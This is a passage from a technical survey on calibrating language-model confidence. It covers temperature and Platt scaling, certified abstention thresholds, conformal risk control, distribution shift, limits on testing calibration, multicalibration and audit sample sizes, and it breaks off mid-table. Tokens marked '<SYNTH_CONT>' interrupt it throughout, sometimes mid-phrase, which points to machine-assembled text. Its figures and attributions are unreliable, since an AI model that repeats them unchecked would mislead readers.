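The overconfident model from section 1 has only two useful options. It can answer everything, with 30% errors, or answer only the 600 questions on which it is 99% confident, with 10% errors. Correcting its confidences to 90% and 40% leaves the same two options but helps the user find the right threshold. Before the correction, a user who asked for at least 90% confidence would have received all 1,000 answers instead of only those 600.

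Some recalibration methods can't even correct the confidence values. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each confidence by a positive number $T$:

$$\hat c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac1{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A confidence of 90% becomes 55% at $T=10$ and 50.5% at $T=100$, but no temperature brings it below 50%. If a model is always more than 50% confident and less than 50% accurate, its ECE after temperature scaling exceeds one half minus its accuracy. Platt scaling can bring confidence below 50% because it also adds a fitted constant to the log-odds.

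Shen found this failure in small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 22.4% of its TruthfulQA questions correctly, so the limit is 0.276, and the ECE was 0.283 even at the best temperature. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.060. But the model's AUROC was 0.477, so the improvement came from reporting roughly the average accuracy for every answer, much as the constant model does.

To choose a threshold with a guarantee, Shen uses graded answers to 200 calibration questions. Suppose a threshold keeps $n$ of them and $k$ of those are wrong. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the error rate $u$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would have probability $\delta$:

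$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom ni u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

If future questions come independently from the same distribution, the true error rate is at most $u$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The tester tries several thresholds and keeps the one that works best, so they have to divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds.

For example, suppose the calibration answers have 20 distinct confidence levels, each a candidate threshold, and one threshold keeps 100 of the 200 questions, with 8 errors. If that threshold had been fixed in advance, the upper bound on its error rate at $\delta=0.05$ would be 14.0%. With 20 candidates, $\delta$ is divided by 20 to give 0.0025, and the bound rises to 18.6%. The threshold still meets a 20% risk limit. With ten errors it would fail, even though its observed error rate would be only 10%.

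Shen's guarantee still holds when the same 200 questions are used to fit the Platt map, if the map is increasing, because such a map doesn't change which sets of answers the thresholds keep. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, can merge confidence levels, which removes some of the possible thresholds. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

### Three certificates out of 22

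Shen tested eleven Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all were small enough to run on a laptop. They made 25,168 predictions, including those on the 200 calibration questions from each dataset.

In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen's software used, the right option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before running any model, which lowered that strategy's score to 24.8%.

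At a risk limit of 20%, three of the 22 combinations of model and dataset received a certificate:

| Model and dataset | Test accuracy with no deferral | Share answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 87.9% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In all three cases, the error rate stayed below the limit on the test questions. In the first two, it would have done so even if the model had deferred nothing. Only TruthfulQA required deferral to meet the limit, and there the model deferred more than half of the questions.

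At a limit of 10%, no combination received a certificate. Sample size explains much of this. With 20 candidate thresholds, a model that answered all 200 calibration questions could make at most 8 errors, or 4%, and still receive a certificate. Even the most accurate model in the study got 8.2% of its ARC test questions wrong.

Certification also depends on luck with the calibration questions. Gemma3-12B had 89.2% accuracy on ARC, higher than Qwen2.5-7B, but received no certificate at the 20% limit. On all 200 questions, the same calculation allows 24 errors at that limit, and a model with Gemma's accuracy would make more than that about a quarter of the time. A model can therefore be refused a certificate because there is too little evidence, even if it is accurate enough.

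The larger obstacle was that stated confidence did not reliably separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The highest AUROC in the study was 0.655, and Gemma3-12B had only 0.509 on ARC. For every model and dataset, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00. Larger models were hardly more cautious, but they were better calibrated because their higher accuracy was closer to their stated confidence. Shen tested only multiple-choice questions, so the certificates don't extend to longer answers.

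### How much deferral is unavoidable

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the least that any system must abstain. Suppose a model is wrong on a fraction $\mu$ of all questions and the limit on errors among its answers is $\alpha<\mu$. If it abstains on a fraction $q$, the answers contribute at most $\alpha(1-q)$ errors and the abstentions can remove at most $q$. So $\mu\le\alpha(1-q)+q$, which gives

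$$q\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

A model would reach this minimum only if it would have got every deferred question wrong. For Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, with $\mu=0.215$ and $\alpha=0.20$, the minimum is 1.9%, but its certified policy deferred 56.4% of the questions. Part of that difference comes from the extra caution required by a small calibration sample, since the error rate among its answers ended up well below the limit, and part comes from the model's weak ability to separate questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

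At the other extreme, if confidence carries no information, the error rate is the same at every threshold. If that rate is above the limit, the only valid policy is to abstain on everything. The constant model from section 1 must do this at a 20% limit, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

### Guarantees that control different errors

Conformal methods are the best-known alternative. They assume exchangeability, meaning that swapping calibration questions with future ones would not change the probabilities. Standard conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) compared this with methods that give a single answer or none. At a 10% error limit, the conformal sets held an average of 1.67 categories. A set of two categories may help a doctor, but a voice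 assistant that has to carry out one command needs a single answer.

The phrase "10% risk" can also refer to quite different promises:

| Method | What stays below the limit |
|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | The chance that the set omits the right answer |
| Conformal risk control | The expected value of a chosen loss |
| Marginal risk control | The share of all questions that the system answers wrongly |
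| Selective risk control | The share of the system's answers that are wrong |

Suppose a system answers 20% of questions and gets half of those answers wrong. Its marginal risk, the share of all questions it answers wrongly, is 10%. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 50%. Basu controls marginal risk and Shen controls selective risk, so their coverage figures are not directly comparable.

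*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes conformal risk control as working for any bounded loss that changes in one direction as a threshold moves. Its limit on risk holds on average over possible calibration samples, so a particular sample may produce a threshold whose risk exceeds the limit. Shen's certificate restricts how often that happens but needs more evidence for the same limit. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats such methods as answers to different questions and doesn't rank them by strength.

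Basu also tested ways to get more coverage from the same data. Learn Then Test can check thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to most lenient, and stop at the first failure, which lets it use the full $\delta$ at each step instead of dividing it. On the voice-assistant dataset MASSIVE, with a 10% limit on marginal risk, this raised guaranteed coverage from 73.8% to 94.0%. In the calibration example above, it would give an upper limit of 14.0% instead of 18.6%, as long as all the stricter thresholds had passed. Very strict thresholds keep few answers and may fail for lack of data, so the tester has to choose a sensible starting point beforehand.

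A system can also meet an overall risk limit while doing badly on one subject. If it answers 900 easy questions with 5% errors and 100 hard ones with 60% errors, its selective risk is only 10.5%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by controlling risk separately for each group, though each group then needs enough calibration data of its own.

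### When the questions change

Shen's guarantee no longer holds when deployment brings a different kind of question. Shen took thresholds that had kept errors within 20% on ARC and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating the confidence separately for each dataset brought Gemma3-12B to within 0.9 points of the limit, but the model then deferred about two thirds of the questions. Llama3.1-8B remained almost 30 points over. Its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, and recalibration couldn't fix this because an increasing map doesn't reorder answers by confidence.

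When only the mix of questions changes, reweighting the calibration data may help. For example, if hard questions become twice as common, each hard question in the data can count double. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ask in *Certify or Refuse* when reweighting is enough to guarantee both a maximum error rate among the answers and a minimum share of questions answered. Without the minimum share, a system could meet the error limit by abstaining on nearly everything, a loophole that Rivest and Sloan closed in 1988.

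The two conditions require different data. Graded answers to the old questions establish the error rate, and ungraded new questions show how many the system would answer. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, halving the gap to the best achievable result required about four times as many graded answers.

They also prove that no method can give a useful guarantee for every such change when the only information available is a cap on how much more common any question may become. Suppose, for example, that a model is wrong on half of all possible questions, nothing visible marks which half, and questions never repeat. The new questions might all come from the half it gets right or all from the half it gets wrong. No question becomes more than twice as common in either case. The old grades and the new ungraded questions look the same in both cases, so the only safe response is to refuse a certificate.

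A method can do better if the shift is known in advance to change only the proportions of certain fixed groups of questions. But certificates become much rarer when those proportions must be estimated. In 1,024 simulated settings, Liu and colleagues' procedure issued 583 certificates with the exact weights and only 8 with estimated ones. None of these certificates was wrong. A simpler method that ignored the uncertainty in its estimates failed to meet its guarantee in 662 settings. In a shift from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to questions about news stories, Liu and colleagues' procedure certified no threshold.

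With newly graded answers, there is no need to guess how the questions have changed. Basu uses error rates from a larger, related dataset to tighten a bound for a new dataset with only 134 calibration examples. The bound remains valid even if the two datasets differ, because its evidence still comes from the new examples. At a 10% limit on marginal risk, it guaranteed coverage of 18.5%. For questions that keep changing, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) recomputes the risk limit on a moving window of recent cases, using labels for a random sample of them.

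## Which miscalibration a finite test can detect

When a finished model is tested for calibration, the capacity that matters is the test's, because the model is a single predictor and has no capacity of its own. The test checks the model's errors for patterns from some class. If that class is too rich, no finite number of graded answers is enough to distinguish a calibrated model from a badly calibrated one.

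### Tests as weight functions

Smooth calibration error, from section 1, is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[w(c)(z-c)]$ over all slowly varying functions $w$. Other families of functions give other measures. For a family $\mathcal W$ of functions from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$, the weight-restricted calibration error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\mathcal W}=\sup_{w\in\mathcal W}\mathbb{E}[\,w(c)(z-c)\,].$$

If $\mathcal W$ contains every bounded function, this is ECE, because the best weight is $+1$ wherever the model is underconfident and $-1$ wherever it is overconfident. An interval test uses a weight of 1 (or $-1$) on one interval of confidences and 0 elsewhere, so it can detect that a model is overconfident between 80% and 95%, but it can't add up the sizes of errors of opposite sign scattered across the confidence range.

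For the two-case example in section 1, with confidences of 0.49 and 0.51, the interval error is 0.245, between the ECE of 0.49 and the smooth calibration error of 0.0049.

Testers can estimate the interval error and the smooth calibration error to within $\varepsilon$ from on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ graded answers. Intervals have VC dimension 2. Lipschitz functions can shatter only confidences that are at least twice the margin apart, so their fat-shattering dimension at margin 0.05 is 11. The family of all bounded functions can shatter any finite number of distinct confidences.

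A finite test can fail to detect a large ECE. Suppose a model's confidences take a million values between 0.25 and 0.75, all equally common. In one world the model is perfectly calibrated, and each answer with confidence 0.6 independently has a 60% chance of being right. In another world, all answers with the same confidence share one grade, set in advance by a coin toss whose chance of giving "right" equals that confidence. Accuracy at each value is then 0 or 1, so ECE is at least 0.25. A tester who grades 500 questions has an 88% chance of never seeing the same confidence twice, and in that case the grades follow the same probabilities in both worlds. Repeats become likely only at around 1,000 questions, the square root of a million. If confidence varies continuously, no value ever repeats, and no sample is large enough to distinguish the two worlds.

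Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) show in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that when a model spreads its probability over $k$ possible answers, even telling a perfectly calibrated model from one that is far from calibrated takes a number of samples exponential in $k$. A model that assesses its own answer avoids this problem because it reports only one probability, that the answer is right.

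Binning makes the problem finite by allowing only weights that are constant on each bin, but the result can depend heavily on the bins. In the two-case example, ten equal bins separate 0.49 from 0.51 and give a binned ECE of 0.49, while fifteen put both in the middle bin and give 0. Błasiok and colleagues recommend that testers who must use bins shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average bin width to the result.

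They also propose judging all these measures against the average change in confidence needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. In the example this distance is 0.01, since moving both confidences to 0.5 is enough, and ECE overstates it about fifty times. But the distance depends on which questions received which confidence, and no measure based only on confidences and grades can approximate it to better than a quadratic factor. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) finds that about $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples are enough to ensure that the distance measured on the sample exceeds the true distance by at most $\varepsilon$. Estimating the distance to within $\varepsilon$ in both directions needs at least the order of $\sqrt{|\mathcal X|}/\varepsilon$ samples, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible inputs. A large measured distance is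 therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a small one may only mean that the sample was too small.

### What miscalibration costs a user

Someone who uses a model's confidence usually has a decision to make, such as whether to publish an answer. Suppose publishing is worthwhile only if the answer's chance of being right is at least $v$. The matching loss is

$$\ell_v(c,z)=-\operatorname{sign}(c-v)\,(z-v),$$

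where the sign is $+1$ if $c\ge v$ and $-1$ otherwise. With $v=0.8$, publishing costs 0.8 if the answer is wrong and gains 0.2 if it is right, and holding back reverses both signs. Up to scaling and a term that the confidence can't affect, this is the declared-threshold scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Mixtures of such losses, plus constants, can approximate every bounded proper loss, so the user who suffers most from miscalibration can always be someone with a single sharp threshold.

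Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, study how much such users could save by correcting the confidences first. Let $\mathcal K$ be a family of post-processing maps $\kappa$. The calibration decision loss is

$$\mathrm{CDL}_{\mathcal K}=\sup_{\ell,\,\kappa\in\mathcal K}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(c,z)-\ell(\kappa(c),z)\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ ranges over all proper losses with $|\ell(c,1)-\ell(c,0)|\le1$. The post-processing gap in section 5 asked the same question for the Brier score alone.

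The model that always reports 70% but is right only 40% of the time has an ECE of 0.3. A user with $v=0.7$ publishes every answer and loses an average of 0.3 per answer. If the model reported 40% instead, the same user would publish nothing and gain an average of 0.3 per answer. The calibration decision loss is therefore at least 0.6, and since it never exceeds twice the ECE, it is exactly 0.6.

If $\mathcal K$ contains every map, the loss is also at least the square of the ECE, so it inherits the impossibility. For smaller families, the quantity that matters is the VC dimension $d$ of the thresholded family, the yes/no rules "$\kappa(c)\ge\tfrac12$" for $\kappa$ in $\mathcal K$. Gopalan and colleagues assume that $\mathcal K$ contains the map that changes nothing and that shifting a member along either axis gives another member. They then prove two bounds:

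- About $d/\varepsilon^2$ graded answers, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to estimate $\mathrm{CDL}_{\mathcal K}$ to within $\varepsilon$.
- At least the order of $\sqrt d$ are necessary, even for a tester who only has to accept perfectly calibrated models and reject those with a loss above 1/8.

The proof of the lower bound reuses the two worlds, with about $d/2$ confidences between 1/4 and 3/4 that the thresholded family shatters. In the world where one coin toss has fixed the grade at each confidence, some map in $\mathcal K$ lies above 1/2 at exactly the confidences whose answers are right. A user with threshold 1/2 could decide perfectly with that map, and usually forgoes at least 1/8 by acting on the original confidences instead. But the tester can't distinguish this world from the calibrated one until some confidence repeats.

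VC dimension characterises the difficulty of the test, up to the gap between $\sqrt d$ and $d$, regardless of which model produced the confidences.

### Monotone and Lipschitz corrections

If $\mathcal K$ is the set of all increasing maps, the thresholded rules have the form "confidence is at least $a$". These are the abstention rules from section 1, which have VC dimension 1, so the loss is easy to estimate. The loss can still be estimated if the maps may also decrease, as long as the confidences that each map sends above any given level form at most $r$ intervals, because the VC dimension is then at most $2r$.

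Although Lipschitz maps can't jump, their thresholded family has infinite VC dimension, and no finite sample can test for the loss they would remove. Take the 101 confidences 0.00, 0.01, ..., 1.00. Neighboring confidences are 0.01 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz map can take either value, 0.495 or 0.505, at each one. It can therefore put any chosen subset above 1/2 and the rest below. The same construction works on finer grids with values closer to 1/2, so there is no limit to how many confidences can be split this way.

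Gopalan and colleagues describe a "stark contrast" between this result and the one for Lipschitz weight functions, which give smooth calibration error and are easy to estimate with. In smooth calibration error, a weight that never exceeds 0.005 can add at most 0.005 to the result, but in the decision loss, moving a confidence from 0.495 to 0.505 reverses the decision of a user whose threshold is 0.5. Thresholding removes the margin that kept the fat-shattering dimension small.

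Limiting how fast the loss can change with the reported confidence helps testers estimate the decision loss, but requiring the loss to be strongly curved, as the Brier score is, does not. For 1-Lipschitz losses and 2-Lipschitz maps, the decision loss lies between $\tfrac12\mathrm{smCE}^2$ and $6\,\mathrm{smCE}$, where smCE is the smooth calibration error, so testers can use smCE to estimate it roughly. But this limit excludes the decision to publish or withhold an answer, which is the main use of a confidence figure.

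For increasing recalibration maps, the decision loss is at most twice the interval error from the previous subsection and at least a constant times the square of that error. So if no interval has an error above 0.02, no increasing recalibration can reduce any user's loss by more than 0.04.

A tester who finds an error can correct it for all users at once. The standard algorithm for isotonic regression, pool adjacent violators, merges neighbouring confidence levels whenever accuracy falls as confidence rises. If equally many answers have confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with accuracies of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, it assigns 0.5 to the lowest level and 0.65 to the other two. Gopalan and colleagues prove that about $1/\varepsilon^2$ graded answers are enough to find a map within $\varepsilon$ of the best increasing map for every proper loss in their class.

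### Recalibration that works for any distribution

Doing nearly as well as the best increasing map is a weaker goal than being calibrated. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, asked when a recalibration method can guarantee calibration without any assumption about the data. They require the recalibrated confidence on a new question to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true accuracy at that confidence, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the graded answers and the new question. They also want $\varepsilon$ to shrink to zero as the amount of data grows.

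No strictly increasing method, including temperature scaling and Platt scaling, can achieve this for every model and every distribution. Such a method maps different confidences to different values, so if the original confidences never repeat, the new ones don't either. We again can't use the data to distinguish 50% accuracy at each confidence from grades fixed in advance by coin tosses. For $\alpha=0.1$, the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ can never fall below 0.2. Platt scaling may still work well on particular data, but its success then depends on that data or on an assumption about it.

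The guarantee is possible only if the final confidences take at most countably many values. Binning meets this condition. Divide the questions into $B$ cells in advance and report the observed accuracy $\hat\pi_b$ in each. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the true accuracies $\pi_b$ satisfy, for all cells at once,

$$|\pi_b-\hat\pi_b|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}}+\frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b},$$

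where cell $b$ has $N_b$ graded answers and $\hat V_b=\hat\pi_b(1-\hat\pi_b)$. For 20 cells, $\alpha=0.05$ and 1,000 answers in a cell, the margin is 0.081 if half of them are right and 0.047 if 95% are. A cell with few answers gets a very wide margin, so Gupta and colleagues also analyse bins whose boundaries, set on separate data, give each bin roughly the same number of answers.

### Stated confidence with 20 levels

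Language models that write their confidence as a percentage tend to reuse a few round numbers. The small models in Shen's study used about 20 different values on 200 questions. If a model only uses 20 values, none of the impossibility results in this section apply, because its confidences repeat constantly, every family of maps has a thresholded VC dimension of at most 20, and even ECE is a finite calculation.

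Hoeffding's inequality, with a separate allowance for every possible test, gives a rough count of the graded answers that are enough to estimate each kind of error to within 0.05 at 95% certainty:

| Weights the test may use | VC dimension, any confidence | VC dimension, 20 values | Possible tests, 20 values | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at least $t$ | 1 | 1 | 20 | 5,300 |
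| One interval | 2 | 2 | 210 | 7,200 |
| Any sign at each value (ECE) | infinite | 20 | 1,048,576 | 13,500 |

The last row has about 50,000 times as many tests as the first but needs only two and a half times as many answers, because the number of answers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. These numbers are upper limits, and careful estimates can require fewer answers. They also apply to the total error, so they may be too small for measuring the error at a single confidence value. A value that the model uses for 1% of its answers would appear in only about 135 of the 13,500, too few to establish the accuracy at that value to within 10 percentage points.

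This limit on finite tests doesn't apply to sampled confidence either, because the share of 50 samples that agree can take at most 50 values. It does apply to token probabilities, because they are practically continuous. A tester can round them to 20 values, but the guarantee then covers only the rounded confidences.

A model that reports only a few confidence values is easy to test, but its confidence is not necessarily informative. The constant model from section 1 reports only one value and passes every test here. These tests use only the confidence and the grade, so they can't detect whether some kinds of question should have received a different confidence.

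### Calibration within many groups

Suppose half of the constant model's questions are arithmetic, where it is right 90% of the time, and half are history, where it is right 50% of the time. Its 70% is correct overall and off by 20 points in each subject. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, rules this out by requiring calibration within every group in a chosen class $\mathcal G$. With $g(x)=1$ if question $x$ belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, the error is

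$$\mathrm{MC}=\max_{g\in\mathcal G}\sum_v\bigl|\mathbb{E}[\,g(x)\,\mathbf 1\{c=v\}\,(v-z)\,]\bigr|.$$

The constant model's error is 0.10, half of 20 points, because each subject makes up half of the questions.

Calibration can also be described by comparing real grades with simulated ones, where each simulated grade is a coin toss that comes up "right" with probability $c$. A model is calibrated if nobody who sees only confidences and grades can tell the real grades from the simulated ones, even with unlimited data. Outcome indistinguishability extends this to observers who also see the question, but limits them to a chosen class of tests. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes a learning algorithm that repeatedly finds a group and a range of confidences in which real and simulated outcomes differ, then shifts the predictions there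 by a small amount. Each shift brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities in squared distance, so the algorithm stops after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ shifts.

A learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ graded answers for plain calibration, since it can report its average accuracy every time. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the hard case, there are roughly $1/\varepsilon$ inputs with steadily rising accuracies, and a few groups are chosen so that the learner must estimate every accuracy, each of which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations. With a fixed number of groups, the rate returns to $1/\varepsilon^2$, because $|\mathcal G|$ groups divide the questions into at most $2^{|\mathcal G|}$ cells and the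 learner can report the average in each. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) proves that forecasting $k$ linked quantities, instead of one probability, raises the exponent from 3 to $k+2$.

For infinite classes, the VC dimension $d$ of the groups enters the bounds. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, compares learners that can list the groups with learners that can only call a search routine for the group that best fits given weights. The same work bounds the cost of measuring the error of a finished predictor with $m$ confidence values. Here are the rates without constants or logarithms, for $\varepsilon=0.05$, $d=10$ and $m=20$:

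| Task | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Learn plain calibration | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 400 |
| Learn multicalibration by listing groups | $1/\varepsilon^3+d/\varepsilon^2$ | 12,000 |
| Learn multicalibration with the search routine | $d/\varepsilon^3$ | 80,000 |
| Measure a given predictor's error | $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ | 12,000 |

Measuring the error requires at least the order of $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so the VC dimension again determines the required sample size only up to a quadratic gap. Computation can be a bigger obstacle than data. Okoroafor proves that even approximating the error can be NP-hard when the search routine is fast, so for some classes training a multicalibrated predictor is easier than checking one. The exact method needs $2^m$ searches for $m$ confidence values. For 20 values that is about a million searches, which is feasible if each one is quick, but for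 200 values the method is infeasible.

A stricter version, swap multicalibration, can use a different group at each confidence value. In Okoroafor's example with 20 values, a model is overconfident by 25 points on half of the questions at each value and underconfident by 25 points on the other half, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. Each available group reveals the miscalibration at only one value, so the ordinary error is 0.0125 and the swap error is 0.25. Measuring the swap error takes about $md/\varepsilon^2$ samples, or 80,000 on the scale of the table.

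### Tests by subject

Subjects such as algebra and geometry are about the easiest groups for multicalibration because they don't overlap. Ten subjects make ten cells, whereas ten overlapping yes/no attributes can make 1,024. A model can be perfectly multicalibrated across ten subjects with only ten numbers, by always reporting its average accuracy in the question's subject. It would still be as uninformative within each subject as the constant model is overall. Finer or overlapping groups would be harder for the model to satisfy and would take more data to test.

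The weighting in the definition can also hide a failure. A subject that supplies 10% of the questions adds only 0.03 to the error if the model's confidence there is off by 30 points. To detect miscalibration in small subjects, the tester has to check each subject separately, which takes many more questions. If a model states the same confidence on every question in ten subjects, estimating its average accuracy in all ten to within 5 points, with 95% certainty overall, takes about 1,200 graded answers per subject. With 24 answers per subject, the size of the smaller categories behind the VC-inspired scores, the margin is 35 points. Checking every confidence level within every subject takes even more answers.

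Noise also pushes the measured error upwards, because the test takes absolute values and then reports the worst case. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated peer reviews and credit reports, where the exact probability of each outcome is known. Even these true probabilities had a positive estimated multicalibration error. A tester can measure this effect by repeatedly drawing simulated grades from the model's own confidences, which gives the range of errors that a perfectly calibrated model would show on the same questions. Only an error above that range is evidence of miscalibration.

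## How many labelled questions a calibration audit needs

If confidence varies continuously and accuracy can jump from one confidence to the next, no finite number of graded answers is enough to measure ECE. An auditor can measure it by assuming that accuracy changes gradually with confidence. Under this assumption, *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) shows that $m$ graded answers determine the ECE of a model with error rate $\varepsilon$ to within about $(L\varepsilon/m)^{1/3}$, where $L$ limits how fast the gap between accuracy and confidence can change. Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit, that self-evaluation carries no information about calibration, and that typical improvements on 7 of 11 major benchmarks are too small to verify. The upper bound behind the formula is sound, but most of these conclusions go too far.

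### Balancing two errors

Let $\Delta(c)$ be the accuracy at confidence $c$ minus $c$, so that ECE is the average of $|\Delta(c)|$. Wang assumes that $\Delta$ is $L$-Lipschitz. With $L=1$, for example, the gaps at 80% and 85% confidence differ by at most 5 points. The auditor sorts the answers into $B$ bins of equal width and computes the binned ECE, which can be wrong for two reasons:

- **Cancellation.** If a model is overconfident at one end of a bin and underconfident at the other, the errors cancel and the binned ECE is too low. The gap varies by at most $L/B$ within a bin, which limits the loss. Bins in which the gap keeps the same sign lose nothing.
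- **Noise.** When nearly all answers are right, the variance of a grade is about $\varepsilon$. A bin holds about $m/B$ answers, so its measured accuracy is off by about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$.

More bins reduce cancellation but increase noise. The two limits are equal at

$$B=\left(\frac{L^2m}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/3},\qquad \frac LB=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon B}{m}}=\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3},$$

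so the total error is at most about twice the last expression. MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects, has 14,042 questions. With 15% errors and $L=1$, the best number of bins is 45 and each error is about 0.022. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes eight times as many grades.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that binning never overstates a model's true calibration error. On the image dataset ImageNet, a recalibrated classifier had a measured calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

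Noise has the opposite effect and raises the measured error, as in section 8. With 50 answers in each bin and an accuracy near 80%, it adds about $0.16/50=0.0032$ to each squared gap, so a perfectly calibrated model appears to have an error of about $\sqrt{0.0032}\approx0.057$. Kumar and colleagues subtract an estimate of this noise from each squared gap, which makes the number of grades needed grow with $\sqrt B$ instead of $B$. They prove this for squared gaps, but ECE uses absolute gaps, which are harder to correct because the absolute value has a kink at zero.

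Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, also arrived at about $m^{1/3}$ bins. Wang credits them with an upper bound for estimating ECE, but they studied recalibration, which means learning the accuracy at every confidence. Their squared error is of order $m^{-2/3}$. An auditor who knows the whole accuracy curve to within $m^{-1/3}$ also knows ECE to that precision, so their upper bound applies to ECE too. A lower bound for recalibration would not, because one average may be easier to estimate than a whole curve. Futami and Fujisawa bounded the error of binned ECE itself, at the same rate up to a logarithmic factor.

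### The lower bound and its condition

Wang's lower bound is that no estimator can have a worst-case error below a constant times

$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}(\log m)^{-c},$$

provided that the model's confidences concentrate around $1-\varepsilon$. The proof divides this region into many narrow intervals and gives $\Delta$ a small bump, up or down, in each one. It then compares two ways of drawing the heights of the bumps. They produce nearly the same grades but different average heights, so the auditor can't tell which ECE is correct.

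Wang's conjecture that the logarithm is unnecessary is false in the idealised Gaussian-noise model that Wang uses for a second derivation. *On Estimation of $L_r$-Norms in Gaussian White Noise Models* (Han, Jiao and Mukherjee, 2017) describes an estimator whose error is of order $(n\log n)^{-1/3}$ for such functions, where $n$ corresponds to $m/\varepsilon$. The estimator replaces the absolute value with a polynomial near zero. For MMLU, the logarithm contributes a factor of about 2, ignoring constant factors.

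The condition on the confidences causes a bigger problem. No confidence exceeds 1, so a window centred on $1-\varepsilon$ is at most $2\varepsilon$ wide, but the proof treats its width as a constant. Within such a narrow window $\Delta$ varies by at most $2L\varepsilon$, which leaves less to cancel. If the auditor divides only this window into bins, the same balancing gives

$$\left(\frac{2L\varepsilon^2}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

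When the error rate is 2%, this is about a third of Wang's value. Wang's formula therefore overstates the difficulty when errors are rare, which is the case it was meant for.

### Detecting miscalibration and measuring it

Detecting miscalibration takes fewer graded answers than measuring it. Suppose a model always states 98% confidence, and the auditor wants to know whether its error rate is 2% or 4%. In 50 answers, the auditor expects one error if the rate is 2% and two if it is 4%. Fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ answers, where $\varepsilon$ is the stated error rate, therefore provide almost no evidence. A test with a 5% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion in either case needs roughly 800 answers.

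Wang describes $m\approx1/\varepsilon$ as a sharp transition below which no method can detect miscalibration. This limit applies only to miscalibration about as large as $\varepsilon$. If the model got three of its first ten answers wrong, the auditor would already have strong evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated model would do that badly less than one time in a thousand.

To measure ECE to within $\varepsilon$, Wang's formula requires $L/\varepsilon^2$ grades, or 2,500 for a model with 2% errors and $L=1$. But an auditor who knows the error rate needs no further grades for this. If accuracy at confidence $c$ is $a$, the gap $|a-c|$ differs from the stated doubt $1-c$ by at most $1-a$. Averaged over all answers, this gives

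$$\bigl|\mathrm{ECE}-\mathbb E[1-c]\bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

If a model has a 2% error rate and an average confidence of 95%, its ECE is between 0.03 and 0.07. A rough estimate of the error rate $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ graded answers. A more precise estimate, such as one within a tenth of $\varepsilon$, takes many more. Better models need more graded answers for the same precision relative to their error rate, but by the corrected formula the number grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, more slowly than Wang's $1/\varepsilon^2$.

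### Is the formula a floor?

Wang calls $(L\varepsilon/m)^{1/3}$ a verification floor and recommends treating differences in calibration smaller than this as ties. The first two rows below are published floors for $L=1$, and the others come from the same formula for a model with a 2% error rate. GPQA Diamond is the set of graduate-level science questions from section 5.

| Test | Questions | Error rate | Floor |
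|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 15% | 0.022 |
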